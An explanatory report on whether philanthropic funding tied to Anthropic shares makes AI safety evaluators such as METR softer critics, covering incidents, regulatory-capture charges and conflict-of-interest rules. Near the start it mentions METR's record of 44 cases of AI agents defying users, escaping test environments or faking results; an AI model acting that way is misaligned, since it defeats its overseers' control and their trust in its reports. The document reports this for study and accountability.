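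At least one of the investigators also sounded more alarmed outside the joint report. In a personal article published the same week, that investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get.

METR then made a policy demand that amounted to a criticism of the conditions it had just worked under. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had collected 44 cases of AI agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

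OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this and liked all four choices, but pointed out that the evaluators would not get the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz can make that criticism more easily than METR can because he has no access to lose.

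METR had much more freedom with its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, than OpenAI had given it the year before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for the report. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR wrote that they "had no editorial control".

Redwood's Greenblatt (2025) has also disagreed with Anthropic. In November 2025, he called the company's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 "unlikely to come true". The funder gave Redwood its largest grant the following year, so the criticism evidently did Redwood no harm. But this was a technical disagreement about dates, and telling a company that its technology will take longer than it thinks carries little risk compared with accusing it of recklessness.

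### When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with a substantially different version. Many people in AI safety had understood the old policy as a promise to pause if Anthropic's models became too dangerous for its protections, and thought the new one dropped it. The change is a better test than most because it concerned only Anthropic and its best-known safety commitment.

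GovAI, a research group that has received Open Philanthropy grants, published a careful explainer, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which sets out the company's reasons for the new policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy had created perverse incentives.

The AI Now Institute isn't known to take Open Philanthropy's money. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the company had always fallen short, with policies that concentrated too much on future catastrophes and neglected the harm AI systems could do now.

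The difference in tone is a good example of selection. Khlaaf objects to the focus on catastrophic risk, which is the funder's main reason for supporting AI safety. She would be an unlikely grantee whatever her tone, and nothing suggests that GovAI privately agrees with her and is holding back. GovAI also specialises in policy analysis, and policy analysts tend to explain a company's reasoning before they judge it.

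A blogger who does worry about catastrophe is a closer comparison. He wrote that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on, and had made it harder to trust AI companies in future. He also thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance what it was doing. If funded researchers shared this view but kept it to themselves, that would be self-censorship, but we can't tell from a mild paper whether its writers shared it.

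### Coxon's resignation

Before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, most public resignations over safety had been from OpenAI. He had done research at both companies. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he thought neither company nor its competitors were acting responsibly, and that they cared more about beating each other. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views, and that he quit two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

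Coxon's strongest public support came from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and conceded that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Fortune (2026), two current employees confirmed some of what Coxon had written.

The Center for AI Safety, a grantee, reported Coxon's accusation against both companies in its September newsletter. That is at least a sign that it didn't avoid the story, though reporting an accusation is weaker criticism than making one. Press coverage focused on Anthropic's own staff, so there is no good pair of statements from funded and unfunded groups to compare.

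Such a pair might not have been very informative anyway, because Coxon accused the whole industry of racing and Moskovitz said much the same two months later. A grantee could have agreed with Coxon without contradicting the donors. Agreeing with the blogger's claim that Anthropic had broken its promises would have taken more courage.

The episode is evidence against the simplest account of financial influence, that people won't criticize whoever pays them. Hubinger depends on Anthropic much more directly than any grantee does, and he agreed with a damaging charge under his own name. Employees can evidently say that AI might be catastrophic without losing their jobs. An earlier sign of this came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development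 (Fortune, 2026).

### The cases side by side

| Event | Funded or linked group | Kind of criticism | Critic outside the funder's money | Kind of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Action Fund and its co-sponsors: a "setback" | Policy demand | Aguirre: companies want to be "accountable to no one" | Policy demand |
| Departures from OpenAI, 2024 | 80,000 Hours: lists only OpenAI's safety and security jobs | Partial boycott | LessWrong team member (former grantee): list none of them | Full boycott |
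| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | METR (loose tie): evidence inadequate | Technical finding | *What could be more topical on the EAF*: governance weak and opaque | Attack on trustworthiness |
| Inquiry into OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Redwood and METR: account of what the agents did, with thanks to OpenAI | Technical finding, then a policy demand from METR | Forum commenters: too narrow, not independent | Policy demand |
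| Anthropic's new safety policy, 2026 | GovAI: explains the changes | Policy analysis | AI Now Institute: dropping the "veneer of safety" | Attack on trustworthiness |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Center for AI Safety: reported his accusation | Reporting | No matching statement | None |

The funded or linked group was milder in all five rows that allow a comparison. But five is very few, and in most of them the two sides also had different jobs or beliefs. None of the rows is a clean before-and-after test like the one with Alder and Birch.

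No one in the table calls for the companies to stop, but some other groups do. FLI organised the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt. Both took Open Philanthropy grants before receiving large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, and both made their strongest demands after those gifts.

This is the closest the record comes to a before-and-after comparison, and it fits the idea that groups become bolder when they no longer need the funder. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many people who had never received a grant became more alarmed around then. MIRI's leaders had also been pessimistic for years before they started campaigning. Still, any softening among grantees would probably show up as a lack of calls to stop AI development, since they publish plenty of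 technical findings.

### Why funded groups might be milder

Many people in the network may sincerely think well of Anthropic. One participant in a forum argument, who had kept spreadsheets on the question, guessed that about 55% of effective altruism's AI safety workforce, weighted by talent, worked there. Another participant doubted this, and weighting people by talent is subjective. But even if the figure is much lower, many grantees have friends and former colleagues at the company and have heard its side of disputes.

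Access to the labs could make a group careful in what it says about both companies, which the funder's money can't explain, and it would affect a group like METR whoever its donors were. In the clearest case on record of something being removed from a safety group's publication, OpenAI had METR take out a passage in 2025, which had nothing to do with the funder. Access also reveals facts that outsiders would never have found, so a group that gave it up to speak more freely might have less to report.

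The companies have also behaved differently. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic ended up giving it lukewarm support. OpenAI also lost several well-known safety researchers in 2024. For both reasons, a fair critic would have been harder on OpenAI that year.

Departing employees provide a rough check on whether the funder's money explains the difference in criticism. They don't depend on its grants, and those who leave a lab in protest have already shown some willingness to upset people. Fortune observed that before Coxon, most of their public criticism was also aimed at OpenAI. If people outside the funder's reach also criticized OpenAI more, its money probably isn't the main reason its grantees did. The check is imperfect because some of those who left OpenAI hoped to work at Anthropic next, and Leike joined it within weeks.

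## The opposite charge: that funded critics serve Anthropic by spreading fear

Other critics think the funder's grantees talk far too much about the dangers of AI, and that this helps Anthropic because frightened politicians will pass laws that a rich company can afford to comply with and its rivals can't. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, where an industry, or one company in it, gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. These critics point to the same ties as before, mainly the grants, Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's shares.

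### Fellows in Congress

Politico made an early version of the charge in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it for Fortune. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI, and his three main allies in that work each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had just unveiled plans for licensing AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

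The Horizon Institute, which places fellows like these, got $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start up and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. For comparison, five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

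A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser to President Biden who was hired under it, said in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. That is a good answer to the charge that the arrangement was improper, but it doesn't show whether the fellows changed any policy. Lazzaro's summary doesn't identify a bill that they changed.

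In 2023, critics cited by Politico feared that the network's fellows would protect AI companies from regulation by getting Congress to focus on long-term risks and neglect more immediate rules. Two years later, the White House accused the network of causing too much regulation.

### Sacks and the "AI safety industrial complex"

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, criticized the safety groups too, calling them an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to sneak in laws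 for the whole country (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a statement correcting what he considered inaccurate claims about the company's policies. Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm owns part of Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

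Not every investor in Anthropic agrees with its policies. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, said he was proud to back Anthropic but warned that the rules it and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He and Hoffman both gain if Anthropic does well, yet they disagree publicly about the company, so we can't infer people's views on regulation from the shares they own.

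Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still repeating the accusation in August 2026. The tech newsletter Newcomer described it as an increasingly popular view in Silicon Valley. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and light regulation suits people who invest in startups. He could still be right despite that interest, as could the grantees despite Moskovitz's shares.

### Would the rules hurt Anthropic as well?

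A rule can cost Anthropic money and still help it, if it costs competitors a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $100 million would spend half.

Anthropic answers that the law should exempt startups. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that good regulation meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules, for example, should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. In July it wanted governments to be able to fine companies and to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Such powers would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else. If the laws exempt small companies, Sacks's complaint about startups is much weaker, and the rivals still covered, such as OpenAI and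 Google, can also afford the lawyers.

The charge is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about these models, and noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. There is also a real safety argument, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have copies. A company that believed this argument would lobby the same way as one that only wanted to get rid of free competition. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on AI chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and probably cost it very little.

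But all this is about Anthropic's own lobbying. The charge applies to the grantees only if they support what Anthropic wants *because* it helps Anthropic, and they have sometimes wanted more than Anthropic did. The Center for AI Safety's political arm promoted SB 1047 while Anthropic was refusing to support the bill without changes.

Something similar happened in October 2026, after the leak of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In February Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. A single national law is convenient for a company that would otherwise face different laws in every state, so the draft is fair evidence of self-interest. But its critics included Mowshowitz,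 who takes the danger from AI very seriously.

### Bass's audit

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators such as METR should work inside frontier labs. Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), responded on 14 September with what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, and asked Congress to investigate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures Foundation. They were worth $500 million in early 2025 and over $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.
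2. The foundation is by far the largest funder of what Bass calls the "Anthropic Network", which includes METR.
3. METR therefore can't afford to damage Anthropic, so it can't judge the company's models independently.
4. The same money supports groups that spread alarm about AI, such as the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism on the subject.
5. As Anthropic grows, there is more money for alarm and for evaluators, and the alarm makes the evaluators look more necessary. Anthropic gets publicity for its models and perhaps favourable regulation.

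The first claim may well be right, but the tax returns ProPublica lists stop too early to confirm it. The $500 million figure matches the Washington Examiner's report, in which the shares went to Moskovitz's "charity".

Growth from $500 million to $7.7 billion, about 15-fold, is also plausible. If the stake had kept pace with Anthropic's value, which reached $965 billion in May 2026, the company would have been worth about $63 billion in early 2025. That fits with its $183 billion valuation that September. The stake is probably worth somewhat less than $7.7 billion, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares.

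It is less clear whether the shares are most of the portfolio. The foundation had $7.94 billion in June 2024. If its other assets hadn't changed since then, a $7.7 billion stake would be 49% of the total. The stake would be more than half if the foundation had spent enough of the rest, and a smaller percentage if the rest had grown.

Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is much weaker. METR accepts no money from AI companies, and the donors it names don't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, though the list isn't complete. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that its first large grant, roughly $17 million, came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED.

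*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published two days after Bass's post, made a more careful case. Gyges thought METR had mostly cut its tie to the funder, but found that it had recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admitted having no proof. Gyges also estimated that the free model use METR accepts from the labs is worth millions of dollars.

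So METR gets some of the funder's money indirectly, and it needs Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set out Anthropic's test of independence, which is that evaluators shouldn't own part of the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition. The operational one is harder to meet, because METR can't do this work without the access.

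Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have been a better example for Bass to use. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

Bass wrote that Tarbell publishes alarming articles in The Verge, Time and other outlets. Those outlets' editors decide what to print. A grant can lead to more coverage of a subject, but Bass didn't show that any of the articles was false.

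### What would happen if Anthropic failed

The feedback loop is the part of Bass's argument most worth taking seriously, and some of it fits the known facts. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown several times over since 2024, and its donors' former Anthropic shares rose enormously in value over the same period. AI also became much more powerful, which is a good reason for a safety funder to spend more regardless of what it owns. Because the shares rose while AI was advancing, the spending totals alone can't show which mattered more.

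But Bass also wrote that if Anthropic failed, the evaluators and the groups spreading alarm would be crippled or fail too. This looks exaggerated, given the foundation's accounts. If the foundation does hold the stake and the stake became worthless, it would still have roughly the $7.9 billion it had in June 2024. It spent $377 million on charity in the year to that date, when the couple still owned the Anthropic shares themselves. Groups that had expanded on the 2026 money might have to shrink a lot, but most of the older ones managed on the earlier budget.

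Bass's conclusion also conflicts with the rest of his argument. He warned that Anthropic might create hysteria until American AI slows down and China wins. Such a slowdown would presumably ruin the share price that he thinks the whole network depends on. To sustain the loop, the network would have to frighten people enough to get evaluators and regulations, but not enough to stop Anthropic.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic also can't be why MIRI or Open Philanthropy started to worry about advanced AI. MIRI was warning about it long before Anthropic existed, and Open Philanthropy explained its own worries when it made the OpenAI grant in 2017, four years before Moskovitz invested. The investment might still help pay for more people who share these worries, and some of the best-known groups, including METR, are newer than the investment. But it is hard to call their views a product of Anthropic's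 success, because the same views led people to found the company.

Neither METR nor the funder seems to have answered Bass directly. The closest thing to a reply is Moskovitz's November statement to the Times, which Jacobine reproduces, about why he and Tuna invested. The couple gave the shares away to avoid profiting from them, but Bass sees the gift as the problem, because it may have moved the shares to the foundation that pays the grantees.

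Others soon took up the attack. On 18 September, Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Three days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a similar loop and compared the evaluators to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation. It also objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, which has nothing to do with who pays METR. It made a better point about power, that the people who define the danger are also proposed as referees, which would be true even if none of them had ever taken a grant.

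### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic does pay a group to promote AI regulation, according to its own announcements. It gave Public First Action, an advocacy group run by Republican and Democratic strategists, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026).

This is a far more direct tie than a Coefficient Giving grant. Anthropic chose the recipient itself and listed the policies they agree on, including the chip export controls. It also described the second gift as one way to try to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Put less kindly, Anthropic is paying to draw more attention to the risks of AI, which is much of what Sacks accused it of.

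Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. That limits what this $40 million can do directly, although if Public First Action has other donors, the gifts may free up their money for elections. Anthropic defended the gifts by arguing that the other side had far more money, and it announced both of them. A politician who hears from Public First Action can easily find out that Anthropic supports it and discount the advice. That is much harder with a grantee whose tie to the company runs through a foundation, an unnamed nonprofit or a RAND programme.

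The gifts don't show that the funder's grantees work for Anthropic. If anything, they may count against that claim, because Anthropic would have less reason to spend $40 million on advocacy if a network of grantees were already doing it for free.

### Too quiet, too loud, or both

The funding can't both keep grantees quiet about the dangers of AI in general and pay them to spread fear about it. Some critics avoid this contradiction with a theory that nothing METR publishes could count against. When METR finds a risk, they say it is spreading alarm to gain power, and when METR judges the risk to be low, they say it is protecting Anthropic.

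Both charges could be right if grantees are loud about AI but quiet about one company. The explanations then differ in what they lead us to expect:

| What the money does | Danger of AI in general | Anthropic's own conduct | A halt to AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightens grantees into silence | Quiet | Quiet | Little support |
| Pays for fear that helps Anthropic | Loud | Quiet or admiring | Little support |
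| Changes very little | As loud as their beliefs | As harsh as unfunded people who share their beliefs | As their beliefs suggest |

Grantees warn loudly about the danger of AI in general, and one of them, the Center for AI Safety, organised a public statement about extinction. But grantees have mostly been milder than outsiders about Anthropic, and few call for a halt. One campaigner for a pause has complained that effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for it because they might lose influence with the companies. This pattern fits the second row fairly well. It also resembles the original worry from 2023 that talk of distant catastrophe would distract from what the companies are doing now.

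But it fits the third row too. People who fear a catastrophe and think Anthropic is the most careful of the frontier labs would behave this way even if nobody paid them. METR's verdict in May 2026 that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports was inadequate counts against the second row, because a group trying to frighten the public for Anthropic's benefit would be unlikely to publicly criticize Anthropic's safety case.

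### When someone else reveals the tie

Readers may discount even a sound criticism if they later learn that the critic had a tie to a competitor. This could happen to SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it consistently ranks Anthropic first. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on how the ratings work. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

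SaferAI may be right about all of the companies. It has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and it publishes its method. But a company that SaferAI ranks lower can point to Tallinn instead of answering the criticism, and a reader who hadn't heard about him will wonder what else SaferAI left out.

METR handled its own tie better. Its old page about Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bass still criticized METR, but nobody could claim it had hidden the marriage.

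METR can't do the same for the Anthropic shares, because it doesn't control that information. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complained that the evaluators' own standard lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As long as Moskovitz and Tuna won't name the nonprofit, Bass can state as fact that Good Ventures holds the shares, and a grantee who thinks he's wrong has no document to prove it.

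## Disclosure, recusal and other ways to contain the conflict

A grantee can only disclose ties it knows about, and Open Philanthropy now publishes much less about them than it once did. It used to include relationship disclosures in its public grant write-ups, as it did for OpenAI in March 2017, but it stopped doing this by default that August.

### From public disclosures to private lists

According to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, the organization published detailed write-ups of most grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default.

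Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that the organisation's views had changed on what was important to share, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy" of staff and grantees. The organisation removed most of the old disclosures from its website, but left a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. Investigators still had to tell the people approving a grant about relevant relationships. Open Philanthropy didn't want to rule out every applicant its staff knew, because it thought it would lose some of its best opportunities.

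Privacy is a reasonable argument for not disclosing that a junior researcher once dated a grant investigator. The argument is much weaker for past employers and board seats, which are usually public, and Open Philanthropy could have kept disclosing them.

On 11 August 2017, someone posting as riceissa used a database query to count the disclosures for each person on the funder's side and add up the grants involved. Nobody outside the funder can do the same for most later grants.

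### How the current rules work

Coefficient Giving's conflict policy covers much more than personal relationships. For grants, it works roughly like this:

1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. It includes family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. They update it at least once a year.
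2. The legal team reviews the list with senior leaders and recommends what to do about each conflict.
3. For a mild conflict, the investigator may only have to tell the other approvers. For a stronger one, an independent reviewer may have to assess the grant, or the investigator may have to withdraw altogether.
4. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that the manager and other approvers know about the conflict.

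Staff who fail to disclose a conflict may face a performance review problem, while disclosing too much never counts against them.

The remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. This is practical, but it could make protection weakest in small fields like AI safety, where people tend to know each other. A manager at another fund wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that if an applicant's housemate were the only available person who understood the research, the fund would discuss the conflict carefully and might still make the grant.

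Most of this wording predates the renaming. This is how the earlier summary from Open Philanthropy compares with the current one:

| Subject | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conflict | One-off and ongoing, with three examples of each | No categories or examples |
| Keeping lists current | Investigators "should aim to" | Investigators are "encouraged to" |
| Legal review | A "material conflicts" list that requires certain steps | Recommended measures |
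| Gifts to staff | Refusal is the default | Refusal is the recommended approach |
| Gifts from the organisation | Needs approval; extra limits for government officials | No published rule |
| Seats on nonprofit boards | No separate rule | Discouraged, especially at grantees |
| Staff investments | No trading in restricted companies or on inside information | Same |

The softer verbs may not mean much, since Coefficient Giving's policy still refers to "required" steps elsewhere. One of the removed examples described a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, which is similar to Karnofsky's position when his wife worked at OpenAI.

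In a substantive addition to its policy, Coefficient Giving now warns that a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a grantmaker's job, and suggests that staff observe board meetings instead. It now discourages arrangements like Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, though it still allows some. Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board would fall outside the rule on boards because Anthropic is a company, but the legal team could handle it under the general rule for other conflicts.

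### What the rules don't reach

The policy applies to "team members". Moskovitz and Tuna sit on the board that oversees them, but the public summary doesn't mention board members or donors. A GiveWell-era policy that a forum reader found did cover board members. The full internal policy may cover them too, but recusal would be of limited use for a donor, whose money still pays for the grant even if the donor takes no part in the decision.

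Staff investments matter more now that anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its list of restricted companies, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is on it. Even if it is, an employee who already had shares might be able to keep them, subject to disclosure, because the ban covers only trading.

Outsiders also can't check recusals, because the rules don't require the funder to announce who stepped aside from a grant or how often this happens. A policy group that applied while Muehlhauser was an Anthropic director couldn't have learned from the rules whether he would handle its application.

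The biggest gap is that the rules mainly guard against favouritism towards applicants. They require an investigator to consider whether his wife works for the group applying. But the worry about Anthropic is that an investigator might be unfair to a group that criticises his wife's employer. The disclosure list also covers any other interest that could cause a conflict, which may include this one if investigators think of it. Disclosure does not help when a group abandons a critical report before anyone at the funder has seen it.

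### Complaints on the forum, and some answers

Around 2023, an anonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Open Philanthropy had a public conflict-of-interest policy, as several other large foundations did. The user also asked about past breaches, and found it hard to believe that there had been none across hundreds of grants. Nobody in the discussion produced a current policy. Open Philanthropy has since published a summary of its policy, but the summary contains no record of breaches.

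Another participant complained that staff with conflicts didn't have to withdraw from decisions. The published policy partly addresses this, since recusal is an option but isn't automatic. A third pointed out that if the funder made another grant like the OpenAI one, it might not publish the personal ties, which is still true.

The main defence was privacy. One participant thought it unfair to discuss other people's relationships without their consent, and said there were already enough voluntary disclosures for a good conversation. The point about consent is persuasive, but the point about voluntary disclosures isn't, because the funder chose which conflicts to disclose, and they may not resemble the undisclosed ones.

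Like Open Philanthropy, a smaller fund in the same community expected to make many grants to people its members knew, and didn't want those members to recuse themselves often. To compensate, the fund planned, in a draft policy, to publish most of the conflicts that didn't lead to recusal. Open Philanthropy has kept the flexibility about recusal without this disclosure.

Asking an organisation about its conflict-of-interest policy is sometimes enough to get it published. In *Make CoI Policies Public*, jefftk checked which effective altruist organisations published their policies and couldn't find one for Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities. Its director of operations replied, and the organisation later posted the policy. At the end of his post, jefftk disclosed in three sentences that his wife was on GiveWell's board and that his employer had received Open Philanthropy money.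 Any grantee writing about Anthropic could include a similar disclosure.

### The rules that evaluators set for themselves

METR refuses money from the AI companies. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks companies to pay the market rate for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo won't let the fee depend on the result or accept other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in that evaluation.

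Apollo's approach resembles ordinary auditing and makes an evaluator less dependent on philanthropists. But a company that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator next time, even if it pays in full for this one. METR avoids that pressure on its income, although it still needs the companies' permission for access.

METR's ban on donations from lab employees may also be hard to enforce. METR's *Why donate?* recommends the donation site every.org for most kinds of gift and says the site passes the money on in unrestricted batches. Unless the site also passes on donors' names and employers, METR has to rely on donors' honesty.

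Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it discloses in *Support Us* that it also gets money from large AI companies, such as Google. Readers can take that into account, though a general statement is less useful than a note on any report a company paid for.

METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove. Gyges quotes a disclosure that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This is one of the better ideas from METR's critics, because it would be fairly cheap and someone other than METR would judge METR's independence. But the review might disqualify many of the people who understand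 frontier models best. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which widens the pool of evaluators, but a consulting firm has corporate clients to please.

METR's most useful disclosure rule concerns redactions. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR reported that, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

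A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic couldn't give them the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The public at least knows how much is missing, but still has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

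### Which remedies would help?

The remedies below each address a different part of the problem, but none does much to reduce the conflict of interest for researchers who hope to work at a lab one day.

| Remedy | Route to silence it could block | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the Anthropic stake | Guessing that criticism will annoy a donor with shares | Possible future gains | No public sale of the whole stake; the couple gave it away |
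| Blind trust | The same, once the trustee has sold | Less control and less public information | Unknown for this stake |
| Published disclosures | None directly, but outsiders could look for selection | Privacy | Open Philanthropy, until 2017 |
| Long unrestricted grants | Guessing, until renewal gets close | Harder to drop a weak group | The funder, for OpenAI; several recent grants also run for two or three years |
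| Independent intermediaries | Guessing and selection | Less control, more overheads | Partly, through RAND |
| Written promise not to punish criticism | Conditions, and some guessing | Little | Muehlhauser's 2024 post comes closest |
| Public funding | Guessing and selection by this funder | Taxes and political pressure | METR and Epoch AI, in part |

**Selling the stake** has become much easier since Anthropic went public, although selling restrictions probably last until spring 2027. Suppose again that the stake is worth $5 billion. Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value was near $1 trillion, so the stake would be about half a percent of the company, small enough to sell gradually. A private foundation would owe 1.39% tax on the gain, or at most about $70 million, and a public charity would normally owe nothing. If Bass is right that the shares make up most of Good Ventures Foundation's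 portfolio, selling would also be prudent financially.

One critical report hardly affects the value of the stake, so selling the stake would remove only a weak motive for punishing its author. A sale would help more with big decisions, such as whether to fund a campaign for a pause, and it would take away the critics' simplest argument.

**A blind trust** gives control of the assets to a trustee who can buy and sell without telling the owner. Moskovitz and Tuna would know that they had put Anthropic shares in, so they wouldn't be blind until they had good reason to think the trustee had sold them. Grantees would know even less. A blind trust is meant to keep the owner from knowing what it holds, but under the present arrangement the couple presumably know who holds the shares and outsiders can't find out.

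**Published disclosures** could leave out names. Each year, the funder could report how many AI safety grants involved a disclosed conflict, their total value, and how often an investigator withdrew. Even totals can identify people in a small team, but combining several years would reduce that risk. Publishing the name of the nonprofit that received the shares would be even simpler, and would let grantees disclose the tie accurately.

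**Long grants** help less than they seem to. The director in the earlier example thought a harsh report carried a 5% risk of losing a $2 million renewal, an expected cost of $100,000. If the renewal were for $6 million over three years, the same 5% risk would have an expected cost of $300,000.

- If the report comes out early in the current grant and the risk has faded to 1% by renewal, the expected cost is $60,000.
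- If it comes out just before renewal, with the risk still at 5%, the cost is $300,000.

The director has more reason to be careful at the end than at the start. If the funder promised $2 million in exit money to any group it drops, the second figure would fall to $200,000. The funder would sometimes have to pay groups it dropped only because their work was bad.

**Intermediaries** would choose grantees themselves, so a critic of Anthropic wouldn't need the approval of Coefficient Giving's staff. They might also have different tastes and fund harsher groups. But an intermediary that depends on the funder's money may start guessing what the funder wants, just as a grantee would. Gyges thinks the money that reached METR through RAND looks like a "shell game". That is hard to prove or refute, so using an intermediary can make a tie look worse. An intermediary would be more convincing if it received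 several years' money in advance and published its reasons for each grant.

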